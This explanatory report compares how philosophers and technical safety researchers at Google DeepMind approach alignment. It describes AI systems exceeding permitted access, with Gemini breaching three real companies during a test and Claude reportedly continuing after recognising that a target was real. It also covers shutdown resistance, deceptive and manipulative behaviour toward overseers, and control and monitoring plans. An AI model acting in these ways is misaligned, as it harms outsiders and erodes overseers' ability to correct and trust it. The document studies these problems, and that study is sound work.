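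Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon claimed to have about 1.5 million of them. The security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people were behind those accounts, and that an unsecured database would have let an outsider take over any agent on the site. The security flaw supports the warning that people would connect agents to each other before building adequate safeguards. The site is much weaker evidence that large societies of independent agents already exist, since one person could register many agents and tell them what to post.

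## Which philosophers came in, and by what routes?

Some of the philosophers who work with DeepMind had published on AI for years before they arrived, so a staff list doesn't show whom its research drew into alignment. This report counts a philosopher as drawn in only if she began to study what AI systems should aim at, or how they should behave, partly because of contact with that research. That influence is hard to check, because people seldom write down why they changed subject. Five kinds of evidence can help, listed here from strongest to weakest.

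| Evidence | What it can establish | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own account | Why they think they changed subject | Faulty memory, or tact towards an employer |
| Employment | The company paid them to do the work | They may have been doing it already |
| Co-authorship | They contributed to the same text | Two of 57 authors may never have met |
| Mentoring or affiliation | They had a chance to influence each other | The influence could run either way, or not at all |
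| Citation | One had probably read the other | Authors also cite work they reject |

For all five, dates help show whether DeepMind could have influenced what they worked on. Its influence is possible if someone's papers changed subject after contact with DeepMind, but something else was responsible if the change came first.

### Hired from universities

Gabriel has held visiting positions at Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and the World Bank, according to MINT Research. Before he joined DeepMind, his best-known article was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The article assessed the complaint that the movement neglects justice, and had nothing to do with machines. His papers on alignment came later, so presumably the job at DeepMind drew him into the subject.

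Julia Haas came from the philosophy of mind. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI*, she argues that philosophers usually give the mind two basic functions, reasoning and feeling, and overlook evaluation. Her argument draws on reinforcement learning. PhilPeople's *Julia Haas* lists a 2018 article that uses research on decision-making in the brain to explain weakness of will, and another in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing in a "gridworld", a very simple simulated environment. These papers suggest that she reached machine morality through her theory of the human mind. Haas now works in Google DeepMind's Responsibility Unit, where she tests language models.

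Arianna Manzini came from a more distant field. In *Arianna Manzini*, a profile from her doctoral years in Oxford's psychiatry department, she describes a study of what young people think about early interventions to manage moral and behavioural development. She later led *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* with Gabriel and Keeling. There is some continuity, since both projects concern when it is right to shape a person for their own good. But the evidence that DeepMind changed her subject is the work she did there, and she doesn't seem to have explained the move in public.

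Geoff Keeling's career is better documented. His website lists his employer as Google, not Google DeepMind. According to his 2024 CV, he earned his doctorate in philosophy at Bristol, was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, joined Google Health as a bioethicist in 2021 and moved to Google Research in 2023. Six of the 22 papers on the CV concern self-driving cars, including one from 2018 that argues against a Rawlsian rule for deciding whom a car should hit. Others deal with fairness in medical software. Gabriel co-wrote only two of the 22, both from 2024.

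Keeling was working on the ethics of AI before he joined Google, and he turned to alignment after he started there. Colleagues at DeepMind may have influenced him, but the timing fits equally well with his having moved to a part of Google that was building language models.

### What HEART asked of a philosopher

HEART, the team Gabriel leads, advertised for a research scientist in autumn 2024. Gabriel might not have qualified for the job before he wrote his first paper on AI.

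Google DeepMind wanted candidates with a doctorate in philosophy or a related field and a demonstrable research interest in the social, political and ethical consequences of AI. It also wanted "high-impact" publications on AI, ethics and society, and experience in AI ethics, policy or development.

The technical requirement was lighter. The notice required candidates to know the field of technical and sociotechnical AI research, but not to write code or train models. That knowledge is probably enough to follow a discussion with safety researchers and see which philosophical distinctions would matter to them, but it isn't enough to run their experiments.

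The new recruit would propose projects, lead them and publish the results, as an academic would. The job also included work that would have been unfamiliar to an academic, such as contributing to the company's planning, development and evaluation of its systems, and working with its foundational research, safety, policy and responsibility teams. The notice asked for people who could work quickly and adaptively, finish projects, and summarise complex material for different audiences.

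The company said it would consider people coming straight from a doctorate, a postdoctoral post or a professorship, but with these requirements it was bound to choose someone already in the field. An appointment from 2024 or later is therefore weaker evidence than an earlier one that a philosopher was drawn into the field. The advertisement could still have influenced people who never applied. A graduate student who wanted a job like this would have had a reason to start publishing on AI, though their CV wouldn't show that motive.

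### Working together before a job

Atoosa Kasirzadeh worked with DeepMind years before taking her current post there. She has doctorates in mathematics, from Montreal, and philosophy, from Toronto. Her own profile from her time at Edinburgh, *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, mentions earlier work as a visiting research scientist at DeepMind and a postdoctoral fellowship at the Australian National University. Tech Policy Press' profile, also titled *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, adds a visiting position at Google, held alongside an assistant professorship at Carnegie Mellon University. Her current profile still lists the professorship and now also describes her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

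Before her papers with Gabriel, she had worked with Andrew Smart of Google Research on how people use and misuse counterfactuals in machine-learning fairness, such as whether a bank would have lent to a woman if she had been a man. With Gabriel she wrote about what makes a chatbot's speech good, and later about how to classify agents. The collaboration seems to have moved her from fairness towards alignment. She is perhaps the best example of joint work doing this among philosophers whose careers are public, although she chose to visit DeepMind and may already have been heading that way.

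Some of these philosophers are connected through the Australian National University, where Seth Lazar, previously known for his work on the ethics of war, set up and leads the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab. Gabriel is an affiliate, Kasirzadeh is a former member, and Haas's website lists the university's earlier project on machine intelligence. But Lazar was working on AI by 2019, before Gabriel's paper on values and alignment came out, so DeepMind deserves little credit for the lab. People also go from Google to philosophy. According to MINT Lab's *Andrew Smart*, Smart joined the lab as a doctoral student to fulfil his ambition of finishing a philosophy PhD.

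Mentoring is another possible route. Matija Franklin of HEART is a mentor at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers. The people he supervises will encounter HEART's questions in a programme best known for technical work, but no philosopher seems to have said publicly that they came to alignment this way. Keeling's CV has a more concrete example, which is his supervision of Lize Alberts, an Oxford doctoral student, for three months at Google Research in 2024. They co-wrote a paper on what it means for a language agent to treat people with respect, and she is among the assistants report's 57 authors. Her doctorate, however, is in computer science.

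Adam Bales came to alignment without DeepMind's help. He took his doctorate at Cambridge. *Adam Bales*, an early profile from Oxford's philosophy faculty, lists his interests as doing good, moral progress and decision theory, and doesn't mention AI. He then worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where he was assistant director for philosophy, according to Reuben College's page *Adam Bales*. There he published on whether AI might take power from people and whether it could be wrong to create an AI that is happy to serve.

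Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel published a paper together in June 2026. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, an issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter by Will, Mitch and colleagues, calls them "Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind". This may mean that Bales works there now, or the affiliation may describe only Gabriel. Bales had already been writing about AI for at least three years.

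### The study of machine minds

Henry Shevlin's appointment took DeepMind further into the question of whether an AI system could be conscious, which Gabriel's early papers had mostly not addressed. A conscious system, in this sense, has subjective experiences. If an AI system could suffer, it might also be a moral patient, meaning something whose interests matter for its own sake.

Shevlin had studied consciousness for most of his career. He wrote his Oxford master's thesis on it in 2009 and his New York doctorate on consciousness, perception and short-term memory in 2016. He moved to Cambridge in 2017, and his publications since then cover animals, robots and language models. In 2022 Google gave him $50,000 for work on language models and empathy, so he too had a link to the company before it hired him. He is keeping his Cambridge post part-time.

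One of Shevlin's papers, from 2021, explains why scientific theories of human consciousness are hard to apply to anything else. According to global workspace theory, for example, a person is conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many mental systems at once. But the theory alone doesn't specify how closely another system's broadcasting must resemble ours. If it must match in detail, an octopus might not count as conscious, but if any broadcasting is enough, an office mailing list might. Shevlin calls this the specificity problem. It also arises for language models, since the theory alone doesn't determine how brain-like their processing would have to be.

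Others at Google approach the subject through experiments. In 2024, Keeling worked with Jonathan Birch's group at the London School of Economics on what he describes as Google's first empirical study of machine sentience. The researchers gave language models a game in which the highest-scoring option also carried a penalty that the instructions described as pain. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. People and animals make similar trade-offs, but a model could also do so because it had learned from human writing that people avoid pain. Keeling and Winnie Street have since written a book on AI welfare as fellows of London's Institute of Philosophy rather than as Google employees.

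Comșa, who works at Google DeepMind in Zürich, argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that nobody can currently establish whether AI systems can be conscious, because there is no accepted scientific theory of consciousness. Giving her own views, she argues that researchers should instead turn to questions they can make progress on.

About a month before the news of his appointment, Shevlin said he had received an email from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude model. According to Varsity, the agent claimed that his work dealt with questions it actually faced. The email is poor evidence that the agent has experiences, because models learn to write from text by people who have them. But many people will receive messages like this, and they won't all draw the same conclusion.

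### Living with disagreement about consciousness

In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) leave open whether AI systems are conscious and ask how a society should cope if its members can't agree. Some people may become attached to an AI system and conclude that it has feelings, while others find the idea absurd. The two sides would then also disagree about how people should treat such systems and what the law should require.

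*AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* argues that experts and the public are already split and that opinion will not converge. A 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel cites in *AI and Consciousness*, gave a figure of 25 per cent for conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. Evidence might not do much to resolve the disagreement. We accept that other people are conscious partly because they resemble us in behaviour and biology. *The Problem of Other AI Minds* (Babic and Wilson, 2026) reviews the main arguments of this kind and concludes that they are unlikely to settle whether AI is conscious, even if they work for humans and some animals.

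Bales and Gabriel's answer is continuing public deliberation, which they think could produce agreement on policy in two ways.

The first is an overlapping consensus, an idea Gabriel had earlier taken from Rawls. People who disagree about consciousness might still find a policy that each of them can support. For example, in November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it had released to the public, instead of deleting them when it retired the model. Someone who thinks the model may be conscious can support this because it avoids destroying the model, a historian of technology because it preserves an archive, and a user who misses an old chatbot because they hope to get it back.

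Where no such policy exists, people might compromise. For example, safety researchers might want to threaten a model with deletion thousands of times to see whether it tries to escape, while campaigners want to ban these tests as cruel. A law could allow a limited number of tests and ban tormenting models for entertainment. Each side would get part of what it wants, though neither would consider the law the right answer. Bales and Gabriel hope that such agreements can prevent both open conflict and quiescence, in which people keep their convictions but stop pressing them.

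They acknowledge that deliberation is slow and hard to keep up. They think it requires respect for opponents and "democratic hope", which is roughly the belief that talking to those opponents can still achieve something. Both are hard to maintain when one side suspects the other of tolerating torture and is itself suspected of being in love with a computer program.

A rival approach is to narrow the disagreement itself. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sorts theories by the level of description at which they place consciousness, and uses a Bayesian framework to give each theory a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Two voters might agree that an assistant has a 40 per cent chance of performing the computations needed for consciousness if computation is enough, and that a computer couldn't be conscious otherwise. If one gives a 50 per cent probability to the view that computation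 is enough and the other gives it 5 per cent, their estimates that the assistant is conscious should be 20 per cent and 2 per cent. The calculation helps them see where they differ. It doesn't settle what the law should be when one citizen's estimate is ten times another's, so they would still need something like deliberation.

A more serious difficulty for Bales and Gabriel is that only people would take part in any compromise. In 1787 the framers of the American constitution agreed to count three-fifths of the enslaved population when allocating seats in Congress. Northern and Southern delegates each got something, but nobody represented the enslaved people. If some AI systems turn out to be conscious, a compromise that satisfied every human party could wrong them in the same way. The comparison fails if no AI system is conscious, but that is what people disagree about.

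Bales and Gabriel could reply that giving AI systems a vote would settle the disputed question in advance, and that deliberation at least lets people speak on the systems' behalf and reopen the agreement later. *From cacophony to hierarchy* warns that the opposite mistake, treating unconscious systems as conscious, could divert concern and money from people and animals and restrict how researchers monitor and test AI. Deliberation seems a reasonable response, provided it finishes before the companies selling the systems have settled most of the practical questions.

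The preprint also revisits Gabriel and Keeling's 2024 assumption that assistants have no moral standing. It holds that the public should discuss whether to let that assumption guide policy.

### Oxford, San Francisco and Anthropic

Philosophers were entering alignment by other routes well before DeepMind had an ethics unit. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it supported research on risks from advanced AI until the university closed it in April 2024. FHI also influenced DeepMind, first through Bostrom's fellowship at the company's ethics unit. Shevlin jointly won FHI's thesis prize in 2015. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was originally part of FHI, and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

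Philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which was also at Oxford and ran from 2018 to July 2025, started from a different question, how to do the most good. Many of them concluded that preventing human extinction might be extraordinarily important because of how many people could live in the future, which raised the question of whether AI could cause extinction. GPI lists 13 philosophy publications on risks from AI and nine on digital minds, none with Gabriel, Haas, Keeling or Kasirzadeh as a named author. Not all of GPI's philosophers became alarmed about AI. David Thorstad, for example, argued while there against the hypothesis that AI will improve itself explosively.

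Elliott Thornley is the clearest case of a philosopher changing subject on this route. His University of Oxford page lists a doctorate finished in 2022 and several papers on population ethics, which concerns how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In 2023 he held a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that was paying academic philosophers to work on AI safety for several months. He then went to GPI and published on the shutdown problem, which is that an AI agent pursuing a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't finish once it is off. Thornley proposes giving agents no preference between being switched off sooner and later, so that they wouldn't go to any trouble to change the time. By 2025 he and four colleagues were testing a way of training simple agents to behave like this.

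His training in population ethics suited the work well, because philosophers in that field have long discussed people who can't rank two outcomes but don't regard them as equal. The fellowship is also stronger evidence than HEART's advertisement that someone was drawn into AI alignment, because it accepted philosophers who had not yet published on AI.

Amanda Askell came in through industry, but not through DeepMind. She wrote her doctorate at New York University on ethics in infinite worlds, worked on policy at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. In December 2021 she was the first author of an Anthropic paper on training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the goal that Gabriel and Keeling later criticised. But Mint, an Indian newspaper, dated Anthropic's announcement of her hiring to late 2025 when it reported Shevlin's appointment as the second of its kind. Askell's job also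 differs from Gabriel's and Keeling's, since she is the main author of the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

### Who would have come anyway?

Shevlin would almost certainly have worked on the same questions without DeepMind. When he announced his new job, he said it would let him work on "questions I've spent my career thinking about", according to Mint. This suggests that DeepMind gave him money, colleagues and access rather than a new subject.

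The others are hard to judge because philosophers of almost every kind started writing about AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Someone who turned to alignment in 2024 may have done so because of Gabriel's papers, or because their students were handing in essays written by a chatbot. Kasirzadeh's move towards alignment is more informative because she was working with Gabriel before ChatGPT's release. Gabriel's own move is also more informative because it came years earlier.

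Jobs may also have drawn philosophers in more than arguments did. Two Oxford institutes that employed philosophers to work on AI closed within 16 months of each other, while AI companies were hiring. A philosopher who moved from an institute to a company would seem to have been persuaded by DeepMind's way of thinking, even if she had come mainly for the salary. Someone can also work on Gabriel's questions at a university for years without meeting him. Schuster and Kilov's work on moral disagreement would be a possible example if MINT didn't count Gabriel as an affiliate.

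The company's effect is easier to see in what people worked on after they joined. Keeling would probably have kept writing about AI ethics at any university, but he might have stayed with AI in cars and hospitals. Haas might have kept studying agents in gridworlds. Manzini's earlier work gives the least reason to expect a career in alignment.

Counting citations or joint papers across the whole group could test some of this, but nobody appears to have published such a count. The counts for Keeling and GPI cover only one CV and one institute, and they show who wrote together but not who persuaded whom. *Artificial Persons*, which appeared in July 2026, already cites Bales and Gabriel's June preprint. Philosophers working on AI evidently noticed the preprint quickly, but *Artificial Persons* was presumably well under way by then.

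## How do its questions and vocabulary differ from those of technical safety?

Philosophers and technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind both talk about alignment, agents, values and harm, but they often mean different things by these words. Sometimes a sentence of explanation clears up the confusion, while in other cases the two groups really disagree about what makes an AI system acceptable.

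### What the technical researchers ask

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues ask how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Their proposal develops training from human feedback. One model learns what to achieve by predicting people's judgments, and the agent separately learns how to achieve it.

Leike and colleagues assume that machine learning can pick up people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. When judging also becomes too hard, other agents can help. Suppose a hospital manager wants an agent to plan a new wing. She can't check the whole plan herself, but she could train one agent to check the costs and another to check fire safety, then use their reports to rate the planner.

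Leike and colleagues leave out what they call the "preference payload": whose preferences the agent should follow, how to trade off different users' preferences, and when the agent should disobey. They claim that their method is neutral between ethical theories if people can supply enough feedback, though the payload might affect how much feedback the method needs. Their claim is close to the simple thesis, which Gabriel criticised 14 months later.

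By 2025 the technical researchers were writing more about disasters. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. They consider a system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and think developers could plausibly build powerful AI systems by 2030. For most risks, they would release a technology in stages, watch for problems and fix them. They think severe harm calls for precautions in advance, because waiting to observe it would be unacceptable. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists had to do calculations to rule out the possibility that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere.

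Shah and colleagues group risks by what kind of remedy might work.

| Area | What happens | Example | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | It gives its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
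| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing it | It overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance | No |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and systems interact badly, and no single one is at fault | AI systems take over more and more political and economic decisions, and people gradually lose control | No |

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work for AI too. They also leave out structural risks, because a developer can do much less about them without new norms or institutions. Their examples of structural risks include several subjects that DeepMind's ethicists study, such as AI companions, inequality and how to treat AI systems that might be conscious. They don't dismiss these subjects, and although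 they focus on technical work, they call governance "equally if not more important".

They plan two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is better training. People will find it hard to judge systems more capable than themselves, so AI would help them. For instance, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The second assumes that the training has failed, so the developer restricts what the model can access and monitors what it does, as it would with an employee who may be disloyal.

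The developer would then make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The simplest safety case is that the system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues thought this argument suited the models of early 2025 but warned that it might soon stop applying.

### Seven shared words

| Word | Technical safety | Ethics research |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Leike and colleagues: the agent behaves as its user intends | *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*: the system doesn't unduly favour the assistant, user, developer or society over another |
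| Safety | Shah and colleagues: avoiding incidents that significantly harm humanity | Weidinger and colleagues: limiting social and ethical risks, from stereotypes to dangerous information |
| Harm | Shah and colleagues: severe above a threshold that society should set | Mohamed and colleagues: often a result of who holds power over whom |
| Values | Leike and colleagues: a "payload" to settle separately | Gabriel: principles that people need a fair way to choose |
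| Evaluation | Shah and colleagues: measuring whether a model can do dangerous things | Weidinger and colleagues: testing the model and studying its effects on users and society |
| Agent | Leike and colleagues: something that chooses actions on the basis of what it has done and observed so far | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: something with more or less autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality |
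| Success | Shah and colleagues: a sound case that the system will not cause severe harm | Gabriel: principles that treat people fairly and have wide support |

The two uses of "agent" are compatible. Leike and colleagues needed a definition they could express mathematically, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted one that would help regulators distinguish a thermostat from an assistant with access to a bank card. The uses of "evaluation" also overlap. Shah and colleagues include trials in which people attempt a difficult or dangerous task with an AI system's help, which Weidinger and colleagues would place at the human-interaction layer.

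The technical plan also treats some familiar subjects of AI ethics as misalignment. Shah and colleagues' examples include a program that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups, and a chatbot whose opinion of an argument matched the user's stated view 80 per cent of the time. Kirk and colleagues might call the chatbot's flattery social reward hacking. In another example, an AI system persuades officials to adopt the city plan it considers best by inventing polls that show public support and hiding complaints, reasoning that people would agree if they knew better. Shah and colleagues call this paternalism, a term moral philosophers also use.

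### Where they really disagree

The most important difference is whose intentions set the standard. Shah and colleagues count a harm as misalignment only if the developer did not intend it. The developer of Ruth's assistant, for example, earns £150 whenever she rents through one particular website. If the developer meant the assistant to search that site first, the assistant isn't misaligned in this sense. Ruth hasn't misused it, it hasn't made a mistake, and one company is to blame, so the risk isn't structural either. The case fits none of the four areas, which Shah and colleagues admit are not exhaustive. For Gabriel and Keeling, it is a clear case of misalignment, because the assistant favours its developer over its user.

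The two groups also locate misalignment in different places. Shah and colleagues trace it either to a developer rewarding the wrong thing or to the system learning a goal that fits its training but goes wrong in new situations. Both faults belong to the model, so they think researchers can assess misalignment by examining the model on particular inputs. Gabriel and Keeling treat alignment as a relation between four parties. On their view, the same model could be aligned when a tenants' charity runs it and misaligned when a lettings website does.

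Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) moves the focus still further from the model. He derives standards for alignment from four duties that he thinks a developer owes its users: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. These duties apply whether or not the user comes to harm, so a developer that hid its commission from Ruth would presumably fail in candour even if she got the cheapest flat in Belfast.

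They also differ on how severe a harm must be before it counts as a safety problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should judge all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI on their merits, without arbitrary distinctions between them. Shah and colleagues set severe harms apart because people can't learn from a catastrophe by trial and error, but by their definition a harm that happens regularly is not severe. Software that wrongly cut off a few hundred families' benefits every week would therefore fall outside their plan, however long it continued. They would leave it to ordinary monitoring and repair, which protects the families only if somebody funds it.

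Shah and colleagues don't specify exactly where severe harm begins, and write that this is for society to decide, not Google DeepMind. Society would then need a way to set a threshold that people with different attitudes to risk could accept, which is the kind of problem Gabriel works on.

### One event in two vocabularies

In May 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies, apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise. Irregular, the Israeli company that ran the test, told Google at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google publicly confirmed the incident on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google said the model did no damage and stopped in all three cases. Neither the ethicists nor the safety researchers seem to have published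 an analysis of the incident, so the two descriptions that follow are inferred from their general work.

A technical researcher could first ask which of the four areas the event belongs to. Irregular was Google's partner in testing Gemini, so this wasn't misuse. Whether it was misalignment or a mistake depends on what the model "knew", which Shah and colleagues define broadly. They call a harm a mistake if the reason for it lay outside the system and its training. For example, a joke about death is a mistake if the user is at a funeral and nobody told the system.

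The test's set-up makes a mistake plausible. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular had built the test around a fictional company whose name, through human error, matched a real internet domain. Some of the test environments also had unintended internet access. Google said it did not consider the model's behaviour misalignment, which fits this account.

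Another possible explanation is that training rewarded the model for getting into systems but never for checking whose systems they were. The harm would then stem partly from the training, and Shah and colleagues' definition would cover it even if the model had mistaken the companies for legitimate targets. Researchers could test this by repeating the exercise in a sealed environment and varying how obvious it is that a company is real. Google doesn't appear to have published such a study.

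The technical description also highlights how containment failed. The test environment should have been sealed, and a monitor should have raised the alarm, but Google did not learn of the event until about two months later. Irregular had found the event only after discovering that an OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

The technical description largely leaves out the three companies, which appear mainly as places where the model went wrong. It is little help in deciding what Google owed them or whether the public should have known.

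The companies are among the main concerns of Gabriel and Keeling's framework. They belong to "society", the people who don't use the system, and they had not agreed to take part. Google gained information about its model while the companies bore some of the risk, which arguably favours the developer over society. In the terms of Gabriel and Keeling's later work, the companies had claims to be left alone and to be informed, and Google says it made sure they knew.

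It is less clear whether the public was entitled to know. Google thought it didn't need to disclose the event because the model had done no damage. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* gives a further reason, that Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped it. OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to disclose similar events. Google may well be right that its model wasn't misaligned in the technical sense, but that doesn't settle whether Google treated outsiders properly. A reader who knew only the broader meaning of "alignment" could easily think the company's statement answered both questions.

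A sociotechnical researcher would also look at the market for AI testing. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that the tester, Irregular, was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When several developers rely on the same tester, a flaw in its methods can affect all of them, and studying Gemini alone wouldn't reveal this.

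The ethical description explains little about why the model stopped. The model may have a general tendency to leave outsiders' systems alone, which would be reassuring. But if it stopped only because these companies didn't match its instructions, differently worded instructions might have let it continue. Qazinform reports that Anthropic's Claude continued in a similar test after recognising that the companies were real. Gabriel and Keeling's framework can explain why continuing would be worse, but an engineer who wants a model that stops every time needs the technical researchers' methods.

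### A paper by both groups

The two vocabularies came together early in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which the technical safety researchers Zachary Kenton, Tom Everitt, Vladimir Mikulik and Geoffrey Irving wrote with Weidinger and Gabriel. All six were at DeepMind. The paper argued that a system limited to producing text could do serious harm. In one of its examples, doctors testing GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients found that it encouraged suicide. Many alignment researchers at the time thought such systems could do little serious harm, and they mostly imagined agents that acted in the physical world, such as cleaning robots.

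They trace such behaviour to misspecification, a gap between what designers intend and what they build. The fault may be in the training data, which can contain falsehoods and prejudice, or in the training process. Designers may also fail to plan for situations unlike those in training. In a 2017 experiment, researchers rewarded a program for negotiating successfully but not for using human language, and it developed a language that people couldn't understand.

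Kenton and colleagues turn to philosophy when they ask what the phrase "what a human wants" means. They set out Gabriel's six targets and his doubts about the simple thesis. They illustrate those doubts by noting that the data for one target may be more expensive or less reliable than the data for another, so the choice of target can affect which training methods are feasible.

It enters again in their definitions of deception and manipulation. Deception usually seems to involve an intention to create a false belief, and nobody knows how to establish whether a machine has intentions. Kenton and colleagues therefore adapt a definition from biologists who study animal signals. A system deceives someone if:

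1. the person registers something, Y, from the system, which may be its silence;
2. the person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
3. X is false.

Suppose Ruth's assistant tells her that Mr Doyle's flat is the cheapest near the university. She stops looking and gives the assistant a top rating, which would be appropriate if there were no cheaper flat. If there is one, Kenton and colleagues would say the assistant has deceived her, because it benefits from her response when its training turns good ratings into reward. If the false statement had brought no reward, they would call it an error. An engineer can therefore look for deception in what the training rewards, and reduce it by changing the rewards, without settling whether the assistant means anything by what it writes.

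Kenton and colleagues take their definition of manipulation more directly from moral philosophy. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation bypasses people's reason, tricks them into faulty beliefs or emotions, or puts them under pressure. Kenton and colleagues count any of the three as manipulation, provided the person's response benefits the system. They admit that this is probably too broad, since it might count a sad story or a frightening picture of a smoker's lungs as manipulative. A philosopher would treat these as counterexamples and revise the definition, but Kenton and colleagues keep it because, from a security point of view, they would rather flag harmless cases than miss harmful ones.

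The paper doesn't record who wrote what, but its citations give some clues. The discussion of an agent's incentives draws on Everitt's earlier papers, the proposal to have AI systems debate each other comes from Irving's, and the possible targets of alignment come from Gabriel's. Weidinger's part is harder to identify. The paper's list of issues outside its scope includes malicious use, worse performance in some languages, misplaced trust and lost jobs, all of which reappeared that December in the taxonomy she led.

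Kenton and colleagues distinguished agents that only produce text from agents that act, though they noted that someone could connect a text system to machinery. The distinction is now dated because today's assistants do both, so much of what the researchers warned about applies to systems that can also act.

The two groups have since worked together, but not often. Their joint work includes the 2021 taxonomy, Sparrow and the assistants report. Gabriel and Farquhar also both co-wrote a 2023 paper, led by Toby Shevlane, on testing models for extreme risks. Nobody seems to have published a full count of such papers. These papers have long author lists, so they are weaker evidence of close collaboration than a paper by six people.

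Technical safety researchers and ethicists have mostly written separately when stating their basic aims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* has 30 authors, including Kenton, Everitt, Mikulik and the political scientist Dafoe, but not Gabriel or Weidinger. Gabriel and Keeling wrote *A Matter of Principle?* without a technical co-author.

### Is it too early to choose values?

Some people in AI safety thought Gabriel was addressing the wrong problem first. One commenter on *[Article review] Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a friendly forum review of his 2020 paper, wrote that most of the difficulty lay in working out how to specify or find human values at all, and that until someone had done so, how to combine them was "a premature thing to worry about". Another compared Gabriel's project to buying a pizza cutter when the pizza might never arrive.

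Neither comment came from DeepMind under its own name. Shah wrote a summary of the paper, which the review mentions, but no DeepMind safety researcher appears to have published a full reply. *Alignment of Language Agents* probably contains the fullest discussion of the paper by members of the safety team. The discussion is sympathetic but not independent, since Gabriel was a co-author.

The complaint should be taken seriously, because if an uncontrollable system caused a catastrophe, there might be no second chance. Recent events support the technical researchers. Models from at least three leading companies have got into outsiders' systems during tests, and fairer principles wouldn't have secured the test environments.

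Some technical researchers go further and argue that nobody needs to define the good. They want a general method for getting a system to do a particular task the way people intended. Markets, laws and public pressure would then determine which tasks it gets, as they do with other technologies. This may also be safer, because a definition of the good has to be almost perfect if a machine will pursue it as hard as it can. A machine that books flats with ordinary common sense can tolerate a few errors.

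But common sense about a task includes some moral sense. To get Ruth a cheaper flat "in the way people meant it", her assistant must treat some tactics as off limits, and people disagree about whether bluffing a landlord is one of them. As with Tom's savings, a developer that has released the assistant can't postpone deciding whether it may bluff. Gabriel also doesn't want a machine that maximises the good, so the argument about defining the good applies better to people who hope to program the true morality into a machine.

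Technical success could also make the choice of values more urgent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that aligned AGI would also create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want will also do what a dictator wants. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this danger, though some approaches could in principle avoid doing so. They recommend robustness, control methods and especially good governance. If they are right, a company has good reason to spend more on control than on moral philosophy this year, but no good reason to wait until its systems are fully controllable before asking who may direct them.

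### On whose terms?

The opposite complaint is that technical safety research assumes answers to political questions. The best-known version is *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in *Science* by Lazar, of the MINT Lab, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science and technology office. At the time, Britain was investing £100 million in a taskforce on AI models, and companies were reportedly spending heavily on safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate" and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit AI's dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying the risks of an AI system as part of the wider social systems around it.

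DeepMind's technical papers give the complaint some support, because they rest on choices that may be sensible simplifications but aren't technical findings. Shah and colleagues define misalignment by the developer's intent, which makes the developer's wishes the standard even if the developer has no right to set it. Leike and colleagues work on one agent with one user, which leaves out everyone else the agent affects.

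*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) is harsher. It argues that "value alignment" still has no agreed meaning, and that the technical focus, combined with talk of AI as a threat to human survival, helps developers evade accountability. That criticism is too sweeping to describe Shah and colleagues, who explicitly leave room for outside rules, but a company could use their work to evade accountability.

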